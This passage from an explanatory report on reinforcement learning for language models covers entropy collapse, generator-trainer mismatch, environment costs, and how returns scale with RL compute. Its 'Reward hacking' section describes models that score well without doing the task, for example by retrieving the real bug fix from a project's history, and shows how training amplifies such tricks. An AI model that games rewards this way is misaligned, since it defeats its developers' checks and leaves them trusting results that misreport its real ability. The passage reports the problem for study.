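R is the model's performance, H is its entropy, and a and b are constants. As with log-perplexity, undoing the logarithm with exp(H) gives the effective number of choices. If that number starts at 2, the model has made half of its possible gain by the time it falls to 1.5. Under this formula, the model gives up variety to gain performance, so performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when the number falls to 1 and no variety is left.

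Some experiments are consistent with this. In a GRPO run in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), most of the entropy was gone after about 175 steps, and the test score levelled off around the same time. A version that kept entropy steady continued to improve. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared two strengths, 0.001 and 0.005, of a training term that rewards entropy. The stronger one prevented entropy collapse more effectively and gave better test results.

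Developers can also overcorrect. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, often to about 20% either way. A token with a 1% probability can then rise to only about 1.2%, which makes it hard for an unusual but useful idea to become common. A popular remedy called clip-higher raises the upper limit. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that this prevented entropy from collapsing, but progress still stalled later, with entropy too high. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about RL on one or a few GPUs, Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The next two versions had the opposite problem, and clip-higher alone was not enough.

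However, entropy is an imperfect warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that its relationship to performance depends heavily on the task, and that it is an unreliable guide on most benchmarks. This makes sense because a model should also become less uncertain when it has learned the right answer.

### Chips that wait for the longest answer

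Pre-training uses text that already exists, so GPUs can process all its tokens at once, but in RL the generator has to write each rollout one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 65,536 tokens takes about 22 minutes. In the simplest system, the trainer waits for the whole batch, so if 511 rollouts finish within five minutes and the last takes 22, most of the hardware does nothing for 17 minutes.

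In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) measured the waste in four test runs for SemiAnalysis. The runs trained open models on software tasks using open-source RL systems.

| Model | GPUs for training | GPUs for generation | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30–60% |
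| Qwen3-235B Thinking, different software | 32 | 64 | 60% |

In the first run, long answers caused most of the delay. The system started more rollouts than it needed and, once enough had finished, threw away the rest, which were 60% of the total. This shortens the wait, but the unfinished rollouts are mostly the long ones, so it probably also biases training towards problems with short solutions.

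GLM-5's trainer waited longest even though it had as many GPUs for generation as for training. On average, every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems, so the system filtered out most of what the generator produced. The model also went from about 20 tool calls per rollout to 51 during training, so two groups of GPUs that are balanced at the start may be badly matched a few hundred steps later. In the third run, one rollout took 7,500 seconds, or more than two hours.

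Analysts ran these experiments with public software, and the leading developers presumably do better. But at least three of the four runs already overlapped generation and training, which is the standard remedy for idle chips.

### Rollouts from an outdated model

In asynchronous training, the generator keeps producing rollouts while the trainer updates the model. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes such a system in unusual detail. The AI start-up Prime Intellect used it to train a mixture-of-experts model, also called INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion parameters. Of its 60 eight-GPU servers, 16 handled training and 44 handled generation. Whenever new parameters were ready, the generators paused, loaded them and continued the same half-finished rollouts. Steps took about 1,500 seconds each with these mid-rollout updates and more than twice as long without them.

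The drawback is that the trainer learns from rollouts that older versions of the model wrote. To correct for this, it multiplies each token's effect by an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, the weight is 1.5. This works while the two models are similar, but when they differ a lot, a few tokens with very large weights can dominate an update. Senghaas and colleagues therefore discarded any rollout that more than eight successive versions of the model had helped to write. Chen and colleagues set their limit at 16 steps in two runs.

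How the trainer applies the weights also matters. GSPO, a method that Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, gives the whole rollout a single weight, based on an average across its tokens. Verma credits it with stopping the severe collapses that token-by-token weights cause in mixture-of-experts models. But when Senghaas and colleagues tested GSPO with rollouts up to eight versions old, the reward collapsed, while a method using token-by-token weights stayed stable. For the final run, they used token-by-token weights and ignored any token whose weight fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. Which approach is safer seems to depend on the model and on how old the rollouts are.

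### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Even with no delay, the trainer may compute probabilities that differ from the generator's. Developers usually use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two can give slightly different results from identical parameters. Each program is optimized for speed at its own task, so they add numbers in different orders, and the order matters because computers round as they add. For example, BF16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

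A small, consistent bias in token probabilities is far more dangerous than random noise of the same size, because it can compound into a large error over a long answer. If the trainer's probability for every token is 0.1% too high, its probability for a 10,000-token answer is too high by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 10%.

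GSPO's averaging avoids this explosion because the average error per token is still only 0.1%. Weighting each token separately also avoids it, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a weight corrects only the probability of the next token, not the probability of having reached that point in the text.

The clearest evidence that a mismatch between generator and trainer harms training comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). The paper introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used generator, in an otherwise identical training setup. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the vLLM run improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. Its reward on AIME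 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534.

In one vLLM run of a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. This failure would be hard to catch, because a standard measure of how far the model had moved in each update looked normal during the early decline. In a separate check of the first ten training steps, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantages. With VeXact, all of them moved in the right direction. The experiments show that mismatch alone can ruin a run, but they used only mathematics problems and models much smaller than commercial ones, so they don't show how often this happens at full scale.

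A small average gap between the probabilities that the generator and the trainer assign to tokens can hide a large gap on a single token. In the training of *LongCat-Next* (2026), one such token could trigger a collapse. The generator might give it a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it 0.01, although the typical gap elsewhere in the rollout was about 0.001. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because a tiny numerical difference can make the router choose different experts.

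Developers have several remedies:

- They can limit the damage from bad tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes capping the weight that corrects for the mismatch, typically at 2, or ignoring any token above the cap. VeXact's developers found that capping token weights and also rejecting the worst rollouts came close to an exact match. But without VeXact for comparison, choosing the thresholds would have been largely guesswork.
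- They can use FP16, another 16-bit format, instead of BF16. It covers a narrower range of values but is about eight times as precise, and at least two research groups have found that it makes RL more stable.
- They can record which experts the generator used and make the trainer use the same ones.
- They can remove the mismatch altogether by fixing the order of every calculation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports faster learning and higher rewards from doing this in a small test. A fixed order usually slows the hardware down, however.

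Senghaas and colleagues warn that mismatch can crash a run several days after it starts. A developer then has to work out whether the cause was the software, the learning rate, outdated rollouts or a faulty grader, because any of these can make the reward fall.

### Why RL environments are slow to make

An RL environment for office work might consist of an imitation spreadsheet program, a task such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a correct table. Each part takes work to build and test. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for an Epoch AI guide, and reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

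The quality of training tasks was a bigger constraint than their price. One founder said that experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Developers worry that contractors will have a language model write the tasks, and a researcher complained of buggy imitation websites that were useless for training. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty $200 task could waste twelve times its price in computing.

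Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Developers must therefore keep replacing easier tasks with harder ones, which generally take experts longer to write and check.

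Even mathematics and programming, the easiest subjects to grade, were hard to grade reliably. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 programming problems from two competition websites, but the websites' own tests were not public. DeepSeek therefore had a language model write programs to generate tests, then removed tests that correct solutions failed and kept tests that exposed wrong solutions. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to grade. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect found that its rule-based checker marked a noticeable share of correct mathematics answers as wrong. Training on those grades would have penalized correct reasoning, so Prime Intellect had a second model recheck every rejected answer.

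Software tasks also need a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model's code can run safely. Senghaas and colleagues ran over 4,000 sandboxes at once for their coding tasks. With ordinary cluster-management software, the delay had reached 2.5 seconds per command. A rollout of 200 commands would spend more than eight minutes waiting, so they built a faster system. They also excluded rollouts whose sandboxes failed, so that computer faults wouldn't count as wrong answers. Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once and exceeded their account limits with the sandbox provider. Some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start, so they cut the number of simultaneous rollouts to 96.

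### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a programming environment that asks the model to fix a bug may contain the project's later history, including the real fix. A model that looks up the fix passes every test without learning to repair software. The developer has to remove the history, check for other ways to cheat and often rebuild the grader.

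GRPO reinforces such tricks quickly. Suppose a trick turns up once in 1,000 attempts. With 512 rollouts per step, as in DeepSeek's training, it should appear about once every two steps. If the other 15 attempts at the same problem fail, the rollout that cheated gets an advantage of +3.87. GRPO then reinforces the trick as strongly as it would a rare correct solution, because it calculates the advantage from the reward alone.

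This can make a failing run look like a success. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. DeepSeek saw the same pattern when it used another model to score how helpful R1's answers were. The reward rose while performance on programming competitions got worse, so DeepSeek used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. For reasoning tasks in R1-Zero's training, it used fixed rules instead of learned judges. Rules are harder to exploit, but they limit training to tasks with answers that a program can check.

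The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year. One founder said testing for it takes "many many iterations". A more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so a grader that was safe for one generation of models may not be safe for the next.

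### What others could copy

The basic method spread very quickly. *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1 a score of 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost about $294,000, including R1-Zero but not the base model. At that price, a well-funded team can afford to fail several times, which it can't do with a flagship pre-training run. (DeepSeek's reported trouble with R2 came from a change of chips.)

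Training a model on a reasoning model's answers was even easier. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples produced with R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained directly with RL for over 10,000 steps, scored 47.0%. Once one developer had released a strong reasoning model, others could get much of the benefit without solving the problems of large-scale RL themselves.

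INTELLECT-3 shows how far an open project could get by late 2025. It scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6% for GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had built from the same base model. Training had become very stable, and the scores were still rising when it stopped. But Prime Intellect started with Z.ai's base model and, before RL, trained it on a large collection of reasoning examples, many of which DeepSeek's models had written. The published curve for AIME 2024 starts at about 86%, so the model was already strong when RL began.

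Reinforcement learning's gains in math were harder to repeat on long practical tasks. R1 roughly doubled DeepSeek-V3's score on the AIME math competition, from 39.2% to 79.8%, but improved on V3's score for repairing real software only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek said it still had very little RL data for software engineering. When Verma tried to use RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software projects, the first run collapsed. Later versions were stable but didn't learn, so Verma switched to having the model learn from a stronger one.

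A founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier often prefer to train on examples of good work, because large RL systems are hard to build. Anyone can now download code for GRPO and several good training systems. But the leading companies keep most of their environments private, along with what they have learned from running RL at much larger scale, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes to their lead.

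## How much does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

The reinforcement learning (RL) that produced R1 cost about $294,000, so a large company could afford a thousand times as much. Whether it should depends on how much a model improves with more RL compute, the computation used for reinforcement learning. Outsiders rarely see this relationship, but OpenAI showed it in a few graphs when it launched o1 and o3. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) uses those graphs to argue that the returns are poor and that cheap growth in RL compute was about to end.

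### What Ord found in OpenAI's graphs

Two of the graphs show o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising with compute. One plots the score against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions. Inference compute grows with the length of the model's chain of thought. Both graphs show compute on a logarithmic axis. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

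Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. A later graph supports this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, the first three for o1 and the fourth for o3.

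By the same rule, ten times the RL compute should raise scores about as much as three times the inference compute. OpenAI's other graphs fit this. Trained with ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3 on two other tests, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison is weaker evidence.

The difference matters because a developer pays for RL once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord argues that most of the early gain in reasoning models came from the longer chains of thought that RL made useful. In his comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model was only slightly better than its predecessor when both wrote answers of the same length. It gained much more by writing about 30 times as many tokens.

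He also compared RL with pre-training, whose compute had grown about 100 times with each GPT generation. Two earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from 100 times the training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many, or six, one GPT generation's worth of progress would take a million times the RL compute.

### One grade for a long answer

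Ord had already suggested a reason for poor returns in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token. A well-trained model can predict most text fairly well, so each token gives it only about 3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single right-or-wrong grade, which gives it at most one bit. That is 30,000 times less information per token, or 3 million times less on a task that takes a million tokens.

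A grade is worth a full bit only if the model passes half the time. *Bits per sample* gives the general formula for a pass rate p:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, each pass-or-fail grade carries about 0.08 bits of information, and at one in 100,000 it carries about 0.0002. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute, as scaling laws suggest, a model that starts at one in 100,000 gets almost no information from each grade for most of its training. Better pre-training helps by starting the model at a higher pass rate.

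These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and some information is more useful than other information. Ord notes that knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of little use. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per answer.

The RL line becomes flatter only if the model learns less from each unit of compute as training goes on. A low but constant amount of information per token would leave the slope unchanged. If RL always needed 10,000 times the compute for the same gain, its line on a logarithmic graph would move to the right but stay just as steep. Longer answers can cause this drop in learning, because each training step then uses more compute. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If answers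 lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which could halve the slope.

Ord guessed that RL makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but does less for everything else. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He expected RL to produce fewer of the surprising abilities that had come with each GPT generation.

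### How far to trust the estimate

Percentages on a benchmark are a poor measure of progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so a ten-point gain early on may reflect more or less real progress than the same gain later. If 60 of a test's 100 questions are about equally hard, a small improvement in the model could raise its score by 60 points.

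This makes it hard to judge whether 62 points on AIME is a large gain for 10,000 times the compute. It matters less for Ord's exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute, because he compares two ways of reaching the same score on the same test. But that exchange rate can hold only while both curves are rising. An older model eventually stops improving however much inference compute it uses, and a model with more RL training may level off at a higher score.

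The millionfold estimate is much less certain. It combines the exchange rate between RL and inference with a second rate, between inference and pre-training, and one of the two studies behind the second rate used board games. Small errors in these rates also change the estimate a lot. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference for the same gain, instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall from a million to about 30,000.

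Methods also improve. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a largely sympathetic response, argues that long trends consist of overlapping S-curves, in which a new method takes over as an old one levels off. It also estimates that better algorithms effectively multiply compute by about three each year, and better hardware by 1.4. Together, these estimates imply a tenfold increase in effective compute every 1.6 years. At that rate, it would grow a millionfold in about ten years without any rise in spending, assuming that RL benefits as much as pre-training does.

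### A controlled study

OpenAI's graphs don't show how the choice of method affects the returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) studied this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 kept back for testing. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the model's pass rate over 16 attempts at each test problem.

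The ScaleRL researchers first changed one part of the training recipe at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some recipes became unstable in longer runs. They combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see whether each still helped. Finally, they ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though the ScaleRL run used newer chips.

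They found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. For example, if the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the formula gives:

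| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.6% | |
| 5,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 50,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 500,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

The middle of this curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so the curve is compatible with OpenAI's graphs. Ord presumed that the graphs showed the middle of a larger S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line and an S-curve both fit its training data very well. It adds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford.

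Under the pre-training law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, perhaps 11%, so most of it remains after each increase. In the reinforcement learning example above, the last tenfold increase removes about 90% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so further compute adds almost nothing.

However, the two curves describe different kinds of experiment. The pre-training curve compares separate models, with the larger ones trained on more text. The RL curve tracks one model as it trains repeatedly on the same problems. A plateau means that this model has learned about as much as it can from those problems with that recipe, but a developer can still change the model, the problems or the recipe.

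Khatri and colleagues found that some changes raised the ceiling and others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for weighting tokens (GSPO or CISPO) | Higher ceiling |
| Longer answers | Slower at first, then a higher ceiling |
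| Larger batches | Slower at first, then a higher ceiling |
| Generating rollouts continuously during training | Faster |
| Different ways of averaging the loss or scaling the advantages | Mostly speed |
| Choosing which problems to repeat | Mostly speed |

The 32-bit change reduces the mismatch between generator and trainer, so an engineering fault can look like a limit on what a model can learn. The larger model, a mixture of experts, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

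The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed isn't fixed. When the researchers reversed one ScaleRL choice at a time, the ceiling hardly moved in most cases. Going back to an older way of weighting tokens, for instance, left the ceiling about the same but cut B from 2.01 to 1.77. A good recipe apparently has enough safeguards that removing one does little harm. Short tests can also mislead, since the batch sizes and answer lengths that looked better early on did worse in the end.

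A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000. For the mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by about two percentage points either way, so smaller differences between recipes may be noise.

Khatri and colleagues' forecasts are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but they extrapolate the same run by only a factor of two or three, which is much easier than predicting GPT-4's loss from far smaller models. They worked mainly on mathematics, and their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute used to fit them, but forecasts varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

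### Why the early growth had to slow

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times the RL compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* considered what would happen if developers kept up that pace, which would multiply RL compute a thousandfold each year. The total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so RL compute could grow that much faster only while it was a small part of the total.

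Labs initially used much less compute for reinforcement learning (RL) than for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Epoch AI had estimated about 20% for R1 before DeepSeek published its costs. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

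If RL compute starts at 3.75% of pre-training compute, it has to grow 27 times to match it. At tenfold growth every four months, that takes less than six months. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than total compute for long. If total compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four.

The cost of scaling up RL also depends on how much a developer already uses. In Ord's example, a developer spends 1% as much on RL as on pre-training. Using ten times as much RL raises that share to 10%, which increases the total cost by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, using ten times as much makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. The low cost of early increases helps explain why OpenAI chose to post-train a smaller model for GPT-5.

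In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another one or two jumps in reasoning ability, after which growth would no longer be cheap.

More RL compute can still be worth its cost, however. Suppose a model costs T to train, half of it for RL, and D to run over its lifetime. Using ten times as much RL compute would cost an extra 4.5T. By Ord's figures, using three times as many tokens per answer would give the same improvement, at an extra cost of 2D. RL is therefore cheaper if D is more than 2.25 times T, which may well be true of a widely used model.

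### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

More compute helps little without suitable tasks, and some people thought that better tasks would greatly improve the returns. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (June 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize likened RL to language models before GPT-3, when developers had to adapt a model to each task separately. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could handle many new tasks after seeing a few examples. They expected a similar change in RL once developers trained models on thousands of varied environments.

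By one estimate, R1 trained on about 600,000 problems, which would take a person six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. To use a thousand times the compute in the same way, developers would need tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years, or roughly 10,000 given the uncertainty. The 600,000 figure is rough, and R1-Zero's training covered only about 330,000 problems, counting repeats.

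Barnett and colleagues proposed getting the tasks by having models copy existing software. The model gets a detailed specification, and a program checks whether its version behaves exactly like the original. They admitted that good tests would take a lot of work and that exact copying is an unusual job for a programmer. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it had a commercial interest in the forecast.

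Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in September 2025 that better reinforcement learning environments would push progress well above its trend. He expected them to contribute a great deal, but thought they had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so the trend already included their effect. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each seem like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Moving a company's staff to building environments also takes them away from other work that may be nearly as valuable.

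Greenblatt made the same argument about failed training runs. Companies get only a few attempts at their largest scale, often on a new cluster, and by the time they have learned to train well at that scale, they are moving to a larger one. He therefore expected them to always lose some efficiency to mistakes, and saw no particular reason to expect a burst of progress from fixing the current ones.

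Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a partial test. It fitted different curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the reasoning-model line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. This is fairly consistent with Greenblatt's view, since the one clear break came with the first reasoning models in 2024. But several accelerating curves also fitted well on individual measures, so progress may have sped up gradually since then.

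The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their RL on such conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the answers. So by April 2026 there was little sign of the general ability that Barnett and colleagues had predicted, although WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Stronger models have come out since, but OpenAI's pre-training also began to improve quickly in 2026, so it would be hard to attribute a later jump to RL environments alone.

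### New skills or existing ones?

RL may mostly teach a model to use abilities it already has. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only the first.

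According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), two 2025 studies, one by Yue and colleagues, showed that RL-trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt but worse over many. In another study, which gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem on two mathematics tests, at most 1% of the problems could be solved only by the RL-trained model. In other work, even rewards unrelated to correctness produced much of the usual gain. *What Outcome RL Buys* concludes that RL mainly helps models finish their answers and get them right more reliably, and rarely lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

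Results based on very many attempts can overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Longer training may also produce more new solution strategies. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported strategies beyond those of its base model.

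On long tasks, it is hard to tell a new skill from a more reliable old one, because small gains on each step compound. A model may learn no new kind of step from RL and still become able to finish a job that its base model almost never could.

The returns to RL depend on pre-training to the extent that RL draws on what a base model already knows. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the larger model had a higher ceiling, which is consistent with this and gives developers a reason to keep improving their base models even when RL looks like the better investment.

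## Did developers fail to scale pre-training, or choose not to?

If reinforcement learning works better on a better base model, OpenAI had a strong reason to keep improving its own. But the base models behind its main products apparently improved little from May 2024 until at least the middle of 2025. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says, without citing a source, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training alone had driven OpenAI's progress for 18 months. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3 used GPT-4.1 instead, but that GPT-4.1 was not much better than GPT-4o as a base.

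Other companies' best models hadn't grown much either. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. The largest models were often not the best, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, very likely with less training compute.

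### Why a smaller model was the better buy

Epoch AI argues that post-training gave OpenAI more improvement per dollar. In its example, OpenAI spends $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. If OpenAI spends the $2 million on those techniques, it needs only $20 million of pre-training, and the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

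Scaling up post-training was also much cheaper. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs an extra $40 million, while tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million. Tripling post-training is only this cheap while it is a small part of the total, so Epoch AI expected the move away from pre-training to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

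The dollar figures are only illustrative. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than $200 million. Epoch AI separately estimated that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million.

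More importantly, the example leaves out a third option, which was to use the new techniques on GPT-4.5 itself. If those techniques are worth a tenfold increase in pre-training, the same $202 million would have bought a model as good as one with $2 billion of pre-training and old-style post-training. So the low price of post-training can't be the whole reason OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model.

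### Running costs, chips and deadlines

Developers may avoid large models because they are expensive to run. OpenAI charged thirty times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. By mid-2024, developers had also learned to get more from small models. tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4o and that year's Claude Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least comparably.

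Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one and sold the small one. Running costs may also come to favor larger models. Reasoning models write very long chains of thought, and tmychow expects that a bigger model that needs fewer tokens will eventually be cheaper to run. A model that costs five times as much per token, for example, is cheaper if it reaches the answer in less than a fifth of the tokens.

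Chips were a firmer limit. A GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have taken more than 10²⁷ operations. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. That would leave about 280,000 GPUs for everything else, so a single run would have taken over 70% of them and left little for experiments. Josh You thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible".

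Few companies had enough chips in one place, either. Transformer reports that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was probably the only site big enough for such a run. The others would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient. To keep up the old pace of releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would also need ten times as much computing capacity each year. Releasing one every three years would still require nearly five times as much each year, which You called feasible but ambitious.

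Competition put pressure on OpenAI to release GPT-5 soon. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and GPT-5 was already later than many had expected. Transformer argues that OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but that a better reasoning model could be ready by the summer of 2025. You's estimate was that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027.

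### What a free choice doesn't explain

Much of Epoch AI's own explanation is about difficulty. It says OpenAI couldn't readily apply the new post-training methods at GPT-4.5's size because they weren't yet mature enough. Getting RL to work takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI also didn't have enough good tasks to keep scaling up RL on the smaller model.

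OpenAI could probably have afforded the final RL run. If running GPT-4.5 cost thirty times as much as running GPT-4o, an RL run that cost $2 million on GPT-4o would cost $60 million on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. But dozens of experiments at close to that price would have cost far more, and they would have taken months that OpenAI didn't think it had. Redwood Research similarly guesses that GPT-4.5 never got very effective RL because running RL on a model that large was inconvenient.

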